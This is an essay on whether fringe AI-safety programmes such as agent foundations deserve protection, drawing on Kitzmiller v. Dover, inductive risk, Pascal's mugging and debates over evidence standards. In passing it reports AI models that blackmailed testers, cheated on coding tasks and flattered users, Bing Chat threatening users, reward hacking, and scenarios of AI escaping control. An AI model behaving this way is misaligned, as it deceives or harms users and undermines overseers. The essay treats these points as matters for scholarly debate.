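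The school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, required that ninth-grade biology students hear a statement presenting intelligent design as an alternative to Darwin's theory. Intelligent design is the claim that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved unguided and must have had a designer. Parents sued, and in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* the sociologist Steve Fuller, of the University of Warwick, testified for the board that intelligent design was scientific but underdeveloped. He argued that peer review and research funding favored established theories, so a minority view could hardly get started, and that mentioning it in schools might produce the recruits it needed.

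Much of Fuller's argument could also be made for agent foundations, as a young program with few researchers that the establishment has judged too soon. Under the symmetry test, a defender of agent foundations cannot reject the argument merely because of whom it helped when Fuller made it.

The criteria of conduct give him a better reason. The trial produced an unusually detailed record of how supporters of intelligent design had worked. Michael Behe, a biochemist and the board's leading scientific witness, had written that science had no answer to how the immune system evolved. The parents' lawyer confronted him with 58 articles, nine books and several textbook chapters on the subject, and Behe said they were not good enough. He had also proposed an experiment that could count against his view, growing bacteria without a flagellum (a whiplike tail) for many generations to see whether one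 evolved, but he had not tried it.

Supporters of intelligent design had revised their main textbook, *Of Pandas and People*, because of a court ruling, not scientific criticism. After the Supreme Court decided in 1987 that states could not require public schools to teach creation science, they replaced about 150 references to creation with references to intelligent design and left much of the surrounding text alone.

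Fuller can fairly reply that research takes people and money, so a neglected program will always have a thin record. This excuses a shortage of experiments, but not a failure to state difficulties or to say what would change the researchers' minds, since even two people with almost no money can do both. Agent foundations researchers can make the same reply, with the same limits.

The board also asked for the wrong kind of protection. It wanted a place in a compulsory science class, which is much closer to policy influence than to pursuit. Judge John E. Jones III ruled against the board, but he did not dispute that people should continue to study and debate intelligent design. A pluralist can consistently take the same position.

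### AI-written theories on LessWrong

The second fringe case is closer to the work of agent foundations researchers. During 2025, LessWrong's moderators received many posts in which new users announced a discovery they had made while talking to a chatbot. Many of these posts presented a grand theory of alignment or machine consciousness in text the chatbot had plainly written. Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, roughly estimated that ten to twenty new users a day submitted posts of this type. His estimate was not a rejection rate, and not all of these users were writing about alignment.

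In March 2025 the moderators published a policy on AI-assisted writing. They allowed it but asked authors to spend at least a minute on every fifty words, or twenty minutes on a thousand-word post, and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. They also asked authors to avoid the stock style of an AI assistant, and they scrutinized newcomers more strictly.

Most of these theories do badly when judged by their authors' conduct. The authors usually can't state the difficulties because they don't know the field, and they have tested their ideas only against a chatbot that tends to agree with them. In *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), Justis Mills, an editor who gives feedback to LessWrong authors, gently explained to such users that the encouragement they had received came from how companies train these systems.

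But AI also makes the criteria easier to fake. In under a minute, a chatbot can write a section on limitations, replies to three objections and a list of findings that would refute the theory. When Feyerabend wrote about cranks, a person who could describe the objections to his own view had almost certainly studied them. Moderators can no longer assume this, so they have to look at things that are harder to produce on demand, such as whether the author can answer a question she didn't expect, or whether a critic's objection explains the changes in her second draft.

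Judging the work takes time that volunteers and a small staff don't have, so they rely on shortcuts such as style and reputation. Some good ideas will be lost as a result, most likely from people who write poor English or know nobody in the field. The loss is tolerable because a rejected author keeps the right to pursue her theory and can publish it elsewhere. It would be less tolerable if every forum and funder used the same shortcuts.

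The policy also applies only to how authors produce their text. An established member who writes every word himself complies fully, even if he mentions no difficulties and never says what would change his mind. Moderators who turn away newcomers because their theories are untested and unfalsifiable need to be able to say the same about an agent foundations post by someone they know.

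## The view that high stakes justify unequal protection

Judging researchers by their conduct treats agent foundations and its rivals alike. Some people think this is a mistake, because wrongly dropping agent foundations would do far more harm than wrongly dropping a rival. Suppose a funder stops paying for agent foundations, and its supporters turn out to have been right about the danger. Developers build a system that escapes human control, the theory that might have prevented this doesn't exist, and nobody gets to try again. Now suppose she stops paying for work on the normal technology view instead, and that view turns out to be right. For some years governments regulate AI too heavily and people miss out on some of its benefits, but they survive, and the rules change once economists notice the problem.

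This is a better answer to the symmetry test than most. The defender assumes only that he might be right about AI, and the difference he points to doesn't depend on which view is popular. Timing also helps his case, since a theory that takes mathematicians fifteen years to develop will be late if they start when the danger is obvious.

Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, because these disasters happened many times and left survivors who could change their habits. Bostrom thought that neither evolution nor culture had prepared anyone to manage a disaster that would permanently damage civilization. In later work, which Cremer and Kemp quote, he claimed that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. Expected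 value is an outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and Bostrom's figure is so large because he counts everyone who might live in the future. Shimi reasons the same way in insisting that alignment researchers "have to solve" their problem.

Dropping agent foundations leads to disaster only if the research would have prevented it, and the comparison leaves out the probability that it would. However large the catastrophe, it is no reason to fund research that has no chance of helping, so the defender still has to explain why his research might.

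### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have a well-developed account of why some errors deserve more caution than others. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He thought that how strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A chemist who concludes that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should therefore have stronger evidence than an inspector who concludes from a sample that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

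Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Its effect on policy is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that restricting AI costs C and that, if the danger is real, it prevents a catastrophic loss of L. If the danger has probability p, restriction is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If C is 10 and L is 200, a government should restrict AI once the probability of danger passes 5 percent. If L is 2,000, the threshold is 0.5 percent.

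One objection is that scientists should report the probability and let officials decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right. His answer is a little hasty, because she could also report her uncertainty about that number. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues more practically that scientists make risky choices long before they report anything, and that officials never hear about most of them.

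Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists have evaluated the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted a different number of tumors each time. In 1990 a panel of seven could not agree and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote. Counting borderline growths as cancer protects the public but may impose needless costs on industry, while counting them as harmless spares industry those costs but may put the public at risk. Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. Countries that assumed there was one set acceptable levels about a hundred times higher than countries that assumed there was none, such as the United States.

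Douglas thinks scientists in this position have to consider both kinds of harm. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence they require, but those consequences are not evidence, and neither is wanting a claim to be true. She adds that inductive risk should make scientists try harder to avoid error. The only way to reduce false alarms and missed dangers at the same time is to use a better test, such as one with more rats.

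A defender of agent foundations can therefore use inductive risk to justify precautions against AI on fairly weak evidence, but not to justify believing that AI is dangerous. He also has to avoid counting the stakes twice, which happens if researchers raise their estimates of the danger to be on the safe side and a funder, unaware of this, multiplies those estimates by an enormous loss.

His rivals do face a heavier burden when they advise governments. Someone who says that AI needs no drastic policies is like the chemist who says that the drug is not lethal, and officials should want strong evidence before they rely on her. But a health agency that worries about a drug orders more tests. It would make no sense to cut off the toxicologists who suspect that the drug is safe, since their work may supply the evidence the agency needs.

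### Thorstad's doubts about the numbers

The stakes argument multiplies a large loss by its probability, and David Thorstad, who signed the *Statement*, doubts both. He explained why in *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast.

He doubts that the loss would be as large as the argument claims. People who think humanity is in great danger this century also tend to think its future is enormously valuable, but if the danger continues, there may not be much future to protect. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. Humanity will then survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. An extra century is worth a great deal, but far less than the astronomical value in Bostrom's calculation.

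One can recover the astronomical value only by assuming what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for a very long time. "Soon" means within about ten or twenty centuries, because humanity would have only about one chance in 400 of surviving twenty-seven centuries with a 20 percent risk in each. Thorstad finds the hypothesis hard to believe, since the people who propose it usually blame the present danger on technology and expect technology to keep advancing. Some of them reply that a well-designed superintelligent AI would protect humanity from later dangers. The longest written defense of this reply he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two.

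A defender of agent foundations can concede all this and still point to a large loss, because everyone alive today could die. But those deaths can be compared with deaths from malaria, which Thorstad would rather see money spent on preventing. He can ask how many lives each dollar is likely to save, and the answer depends heavily on the probability.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. Thorstad is reluctant to give a figure, but thinks it should be a couple of orders of magnitude lower. Species are hard to kill, and many last for millions of years. He knows of only one mammal that disease has driven to extinction, a rat that lived on a single island. As researchers looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, each came to seem unlikely to kill everyone. Thorstad complains that their concern then moved to the risks that are hardest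 to study, such as future AI. He calls this shift "regression to the inscrutable".

This would be good reasoning if they had known from the start that something was likely to kill everyone, because ruling out nine possible causes would then make the tenth more likely. Without that knowledge, ruling out causes should make people less worried overall. Someone who gave ten causes a 1 percent chance each and has since ruled out nine is left with 1 percent, not 10.

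The objection succeeds against anyone who fears AI only because they have ruled out the other causes, but many alignment researchers have separate reasons, such as the argument about convergent subgoals. Thorstad also gave the interview before the attack on Hugging Face. That attack came nowhere near causing extinction, but it gave researchers some direct evidence about the behavior they fear.

Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad about surveys in which specialists put the risk of extinction this century at about one in twenty and skilled forecasters put it at about one in a hundred. Thorstad replied that the individual answers vary widely, as they would if people were mostly guessing. When the true figure is tiny, averages of such answers tend to be too high. If nine people say one in 10,000 and a tenth person says one in ten, the average is about one in a hundred. A median avoids this problem,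 but it can't make guesses reliable. He also pointed out that skilled forecasters earned their reputations by predicting events a year or two ahead.

Thorstad often says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he meant only that it was implausible. He added that when he talks with effective altruists, both sides usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence for the claims. They still disagree about how plausible the claims were to begin with, and neither side has more reasons to offer.

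This answer is honest, but it limits how the slogan can be used. Thorstad can use it to explain why he is unpersuaded, and a funder who shares his starting point can use it to turn down a grant. It gives someone with a different starting point no reason to agree. A researcher who finds it extraordinary that machines could outperform people at most jobs and still be a normal technology could use the same words to demand extraordinary evidence from Narayanan and Kapoor.

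### The harm that mistaken precautions do

The stakes argument also assumes that overreacting does modest, reversible harm, which Cremer and Kemp doubt. Governments often respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keeping them, a habit Cremer and Kemp call the Stomp Reflex. The United States passed the Patriot Act forty-five days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and its provisions came to support a vast surveillance network. The danger of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build an unprecedented system of military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp argue that this made the United States less democratic without clearly making it safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

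Cremer and Kemp think fear of extinction would be used to justify the most extreme measures. They cite a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered how civilization could survive if someone invented a technology that made destroying it easy. One option he described was to have everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police before a crime took place. Bostrom was asking what such a world might need, but the paper appeared in a policy journal and listed policy implications. Cremer and Kemp also note that the armies, large technology companies and powerful states that would run the surveillance are often the ones building the dangerous technology.

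Thorstad sees a more ordinary harm. He told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying about existential risk had provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general, and that legislators had therefore failed to act on deepfake pornography, fraud and autonomous weapons. He also thinks that philanthropic money and media attention have drawn academics away from these problems. Pierson doubted that such problems lacked support, because philosophy departments were advertising so many jobs in AI ethics. Neither Thorstad nor Pierson had measured the harm, so its size is uncertain.

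All these harms come from policy and lobbying rather than from theorems about idealized agents, so the examples do little to justify stopping anyone from pursuing agent foundations. They do give good reason to doubt that errors on one side are always reversible. If emergency powers tend to become permanent, the work of a rival who could have shown that the emergency was imaginary may also be too important to lose.

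### What research is worth as the stakes rise

A small calculation suggests that a funder should not care less about research that might show a catastrophe isn't coming just because the catastrophe would be larger. Suppose, as before, that restriction causes a loss of 10 and fully averts a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 200, and that the probability of danger is 0.1.

Without further research, the government compares a certain cost of 10 with an expected loss of 20, and restricts. Now suppose that research could tell it for certain whether the danger is real. It would restrict only if the danger were real, which happens one time in ten, so its average cost would fall to 1. The value of the research is the difference:

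min(C, pL) − pC = min(10, 20) − 1 = 9

If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 2,000, the expected loss without restriction rises to 200. The government still restricts, at a loss of 10, and the research is still worth 9.

| Loss L | Expected loss without restriction | Best choice before research | Value of perfect research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Leave AI unrestricted | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | Either | 9 |
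| 200 | 20 | Restrict | 9 |
| 2,000 | 200 | Restrict | 9 |

When restriction is the default, proof that the danger is real changes nothing, because the government would restrict anyway. The research helps only when it shows that the danger is absent. That happens nine times in ten and avoids restriction's harm of 10 each time, however bad the catastrophe would have been. In this case, higher stakes do not lower the value of a rival's or critic's research, and greater harm from restriction raises it. If permanent surveillance raised that harm to 150, the same research would be worth 135 when the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000.

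The calculation assumes that the research is never wrong, that it arrives in time, and that the government acts on it and cares only about average costs. It also assumes that restriction works completely and that the government can lift it. Changing these assumptions helps the defender of agent foundations in some cases and his critics in others.

If a government leaves AI unrestricted by default, even though the numbers favor restriction, research that settled the question would be worth 19 when the loss is 200 and 199 when it is 2,000. Almost all of the increase comes from discovering that the danger is real. High stakes are then a strong argument for studying the danger, although the government could get part of that benefit simply by restricting AI now.

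Restriction may also fail. Suppose it prevents only 90 percent of the loss. Agent foundations researchers hope to contribute to a method that would prevent the rest. Such a method would be worth 2 at the lower stakes and 20 at the higher, while the rival's research would be worth 9 in both cases. Higher stakes could therefore justify giving prevention a larger share of a fixed budget, even though the rival's work is as valuable as before.

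The most important assumption is that research never errs. Suppose a study always recognizes when AI is safe, but gives a false all-clear in one out of ten cases where it is dangerous. When the loss is 200, the study is still worth about 7. When the loss is 2,000, the study is worth nothing, because the remaining chance of disaster is too great a risk and the government should ignore an all-clear. In this case, higher stakes reduce the value of reassuring research. But if the study missed the danger only once in a hundred times, it would again be worth about 7, even with a loss of 2,000. A funder who believes the stakes are very high should therefore expect more rigor from the people who say AI is safe, and may have to pay them more to achieve it.

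### Naming a larger catastrophe

Anyone can claim that the stakes are high. A newcomer who sends an AI-written theory to LessWrong could add that humanity will perish unless people take it seriously. If a funder gives him one chance in a million of being right and the claimed loss is a billion, his theory has an expected value of 1,000, well above most grant applications. He can offset a lower probability by claiming a larger loss.

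Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. In the version that Cremer and Kemp retell, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises in return to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the chance that the man is a wizard isn't quite zero, and the reward is large enough to outweigh the doubt. Cremer and Kemp know of no consistent and practical solution, but they suggest that the field set a threshold of plausibility and spend little on risks below it. Douglas makes a similar exception when she says that nobody needs to consider the consequences of being struck by a meteorite, because it is so unlikely.

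A threshold like this will exclude some real dangers that nobody can yet show to be plausible. Thorstad accepts that true claims of this kind exist, but compares finding them to looking for a needle in a haystack when one can't easily tell needles from hay. He imagines a foundation in 1930 that stopped feeding the unemployed to improve the distant future. Perhaps it would have worked to prevent the Second World War, but he thinks it might well have funded eugenics instead, which many wealthy Americans admired at the time.

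Defenders of AI risk research usually answer that their argument differs from Pascal's mugging because the probability of an AI catastrophe this century is well above any reasonable threshold. They may be right, and if so, the newcomer's theory doesn't undermine their argument. But they can't show that the probability is that high by pointing to the size of the catastrophe, since Pascal's mugger describes a larger one. They have to support the claim with evidence and let other people check it.

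The newcomer's case also shows how much critics can contribute. Suppose fear of his catastrophe led a government to restrict AI at a cost of 10. Someone who could prove the theory false would save the government almost all of the 10, because the theory is almost certainly false. Once people have started to act on a predicted catastrophe, a good refutation is worth more if the catastrophe is less likely.

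High stakes are therefore a sound reason to pursue and fund more research on the danger, even before it has results, provided the danger is plausible and the research has some chance of reducing it or showing how large it is. They don't justify asking reviewers to be lenient, and they make competent critics more useful to a funder. Academic journals don't always publish such critics. Two journals rejected Thorstad's paper on whether AI systems would seek power. In a letter that Thorstad read aloud to Pierson and Gibert, an editor at one of them wrote that publishing a critique might lend legitimacy to the arguments it attacked. Thorstad largely agreed with the editor's low opinion of those arguments. But people were already using them to direct money and careers, and will continue to do so whether or not a journal examines the arguments.

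## The view that everyone should meet the same demand for evidence

A funder also passes the symmetry test if she funds neither the agent foundations researcher nor the proponent of the normal technology view until they have results. Several critics of AI risk research seem to want something like this. But most of them are talking about laws, and a demand for evidence is easier to justify for a proposal to restrict what other people may do than for a proposal to prove a theorem.

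### Probabilities without a method

Debates about AI policy often depend on a probability estimate, such as a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a few decades. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any such estimate. They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing open models, the people who lose out deserve an explanation, and a 10 percent forecast doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can say how they arrived at it.

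Evidence for a probability usually comes from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. No choice of class is uniquely correct, and a different one might change the estimate by 20 percent, but an insurer can tolerate that. Political events are harder to compare with past cases. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that no country had ever left the euro when people worried in 2015 that Greece would, yet a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether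 people would lose control of it.

A forecaster with a good enough theory doesn't need close precedents. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a calculation of how much computing power AGI will need, based on the assumption that it will need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption far weaker than the astronomers' physics, and it has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

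Without precedents or a theory, a forecaster has only her own judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

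A good track record might seem to make up for the missing explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, so he exaggerates very rare dangers. Call this floor ε. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of questions. On those, F does better by an amount of order ε under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, so her average advantage is of order ε². Luck moves an average over N questions by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage shows up reliably only when luck is much smaller than it:

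√(0.1/N) ≪ ε², so N must be roughly 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

With the Brier score, another common method, it would take about a trillion forecasts.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. If both answered the same thousand questions about events with probabilities below 1 percent, F would get the better logarithmic score more than nine times in ten. So a patient organizer could catch people who exaggerate rare dangers in general. The lack of a reference class is a more serious problem, because she still wouldn't know whether someone who is good at estimating rare floods is also good at estimating the danger from AI.

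Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. If she is unsure, she does better to report the high end of her range.

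Another difficulty, which a reader of the essay noticed, is that when someone gives a probability of AI catastrophe, it is unclear what they assume about efforts to prevent one. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody intervenes, but there is no AI without human action, and companies make their systems more controllable partly so that they sell. Even with a reliable figure, a government wouldn't know how much a particular law would reduce the danger.

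All of this concerns public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they think such forecasts may help private decision-makers. They also want governments to adopt policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander objected in the comments on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that one can know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, just as someone can know that smoking is bad for her without knowing how bad. But they would still need evidence for the direction, and the reasons they give elsewhere, such as the danger of depending on a few companies'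 models, are arguments and historical comparisons of the sort they find insufficient from the other side.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" and falls on people who want to restrict AI, since they want to limit others' freedom. The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden on the other side. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues from inductive risk that people who want to set the danger aside must meet an extremely high standard. He was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

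Price borrows two examples from Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms to avoid sending a heart attack patient home, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price applies the doctors' standard to AI risk, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor apply the courts' standard to AI regulation.

The two positions can both be right, as long as nobody treats a decision to investigate a danger as permission to restrict AI. Price is mostly talking about taking a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about stopping people from building or releasing AI. An emergency doctor makes a similar distinction when she tests nearly everyone who comes in with chest pain but operates on only some of them.

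They do disagree about rough probabilities. Price says officials often have to use them, because doing nothing is also a decision. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. No large trials had settled the matter, so Price thinks this case differs from AI only in degree. However, he concedes that the people who warned against the launch had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has that kind of knowledge of a superintelligent system.

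### Testable predictions about earlier systems

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) demand evidence for a theory as well as for policies based on it. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They would lose their business if those critics won, which is a good reason to check their argument carefully but doesn't show that it is wrong.

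Barnett and colleagues criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences alien to ours, and that once it is powerful enough it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence. They think it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof.

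Yudkowsky and Soares do list some evidence in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things, so the examples fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares also discount good behavior because many different goals could lead a system to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make a coworker's homemade cookies look like a possible plot to poison the office.

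Barnett and colleagues then attack the theory directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped human beings in ways nobody could have predicted, such as giving them a taste for ice cream. But evolution can act on a person only through her genome, which contains little information compared with her brain and nothing she learned during her life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts all the network's internal settings directly. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like the way people learn. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very likely condemn it too.

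They also reject the claim that developers will get only one try. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which the systems are, like Microsoft, too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but unable to take over the world. During that stage, people can observe problems and correct them. They point to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much better at following instructions as the company found and patched faults. This is good evidence about systems that could not resist correction, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about systems that could, so each side's confidence depends on how well lessons from the earlier systems apply to the later ones.

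A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay complained that they allowed only empirical evidence to count. This is a little unfair, since a good part of the essay is about the theoretical argument. But Barnett and colleagues demand predictions without discussing that a prediction can test a theory only against alternatives that predict something different. Someone who expected AI to remain a passive tool makes different predictions from Yudkowsky about the next few years. Someone who expects capable, independent agents that turn out to be safe may predict the same events as he does until the end. If so, nothing observed before then would favor either theory. Still, both people can say in advance what they expect, and someone who risks being wrong in this way deserves more credit than someone who only explains results after they arrive.

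The theory of human-like drives also has difficulty meeting this standard, because it is hard to think of a misdeed that would count as alien when people have blackmailed, cheated, flattered and killed. Both sides could explain the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Barnett and colleagues could call it reward hacking, in which a system pursues its score instead of its task, and they had named reward hacking among the most plausible risks. Yudkowsky and Soares could call it the result of strange motives that nobody intended. If neither side said beforehand what its theory ruled out, the attack is not evidence for one theory over the other.

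### Evidence that arrives too late

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen coauthors, including Narayanan, called for AI policy based on science. They wrote that the risks used to justify a "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that such a demand can prevent the evidence from ever appearing.

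Their reason is that much of the evidence belongs to companies that have little interest in sharing it. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use the document in court. A government that waits for proof may therefore be waiting for evidence that lawyers have advised companies not to record.

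Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler prejudice persists in the words the model associates with different people. A high standard of evidence would therefore delay action on some of the present harms that AI ethics researchers study, as well as on future catastrophes. Dangers without a precedent are even harder to show. Before the *Challenger* disaster, a run of successful launches had made the shuttle program's engineers too comfortable.

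Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for evidence with what a doctor told Congress about tobacco in 1965, and challenge readers to tell them apart. The comparison shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but it shows less about whether the demand is wrong for AI. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so tobacco's defenders were rejecting evidence they already had. Officials who ask about AI takeover are asking for evidence that may not exist.

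Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as when the company must print nutrition facts on the packet. Knowing little about an ingredient may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label. The paper lists fifteen process measures for AI, such as registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By February 2025 the European Union had adopted most of these at least in part, while Britain and the United States each had little beyond a government institute for studying AI.

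They answer the complaint about cost by noting that the largest developers had already promised to do some of this voluntarily. Another complaint is that the information might lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that persuading people is the purpose of evidence.

But labels would not help much if the first clear evidence of danger were the disaster itself. In that case a government would have to decide on substantive limits without evidence, and Casper and colleagues don't say how it should. They say only that lack of understanding can be a legitimate reason for delay, though not always a decisive one.

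They also criticize Bommasani's group for vagueness and failing to disclose that five of its seventeen members had ties to companies that regulation might affect. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of coauthors answered much of this criticism. They disclosed such ties and recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from lawsuits. They also suggested agreeing in advance on which evidence should trigger which policy. People who expect the evidence at very different times, or never, can still agree to such a rule.

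The table shows what each of these people requires evidence for.

| Who | Needs evidence | Can go ahead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Restrictions on developing AI | Academic forecasting, and policies that help even if the risk is negligible |
| Barnett and colleagues | Believing a theory of doom, or basing policy on it | They set no conditions for research |
| Bommasani's group | Policies that are costly or hard to reverse | Measures that produce evidence |
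| Casper and colleagues | Usually, limits on what developers may build or release | Registration, reporting and disclosure |
| Price | Dismissing a catastrophic risk | Taking the risk seriously |

None of them says researchers must have results before they start work, so they don't support the funder who turned away both applicants. She may have other good reasons, such as a small budget. But if an agent foundations researcher tells legislators to halt AI development, his theorems about idealized agents are not the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

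### The predictive record of the normal technology view

People who demand testable predictions should be willing to make some. Narayanan and Kapoor have made a few, though some are loose. In his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will look like in 2027, he and Kapoor reply that it will look much as it did in 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect a transformation.

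Proponents of the normal technology view have some reason to be cautious about predicting AI's effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like in 2026, and AI as Normal Technology credits him with eerie accuracy about the technology but not about its social effects. If those effects are that hard to foresee, it is sensible to say little about them. But with few predictions to check, the normal technology view will gain credibility slowly.

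The share of firms that use AI is one of the few things anyone can check now. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share of American firms using AI had risen from about 18 percent to 22 percent in eight months. Proponents of the normal technology view can fairly point out that almost four in five firms still don't use it.

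The forecast depends on the curve fitted to the figure. If the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years and nine in ten in about eleven. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will reach half in about three and a half years and nine in ten in about nine. Either forecast is compatible with slow change, because a firm can use AI to draft letters without reorganizing anything. But neither would be slow compared with the spread of electricity, so the figure doesn't clearly favor one side.

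Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure how much people use AI, and for what. They report that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. Both are good examples of slow diffusion, but use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So at least part of the obstacle was having to choose a model from a menu, which OpenAI could change overnight, rather than habits that take people years to change.

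AI's abilities grew much faster than its use by ordinary firms. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score rose from about half a percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September. Companies that build AI have also adopted it quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they warrant some caution.

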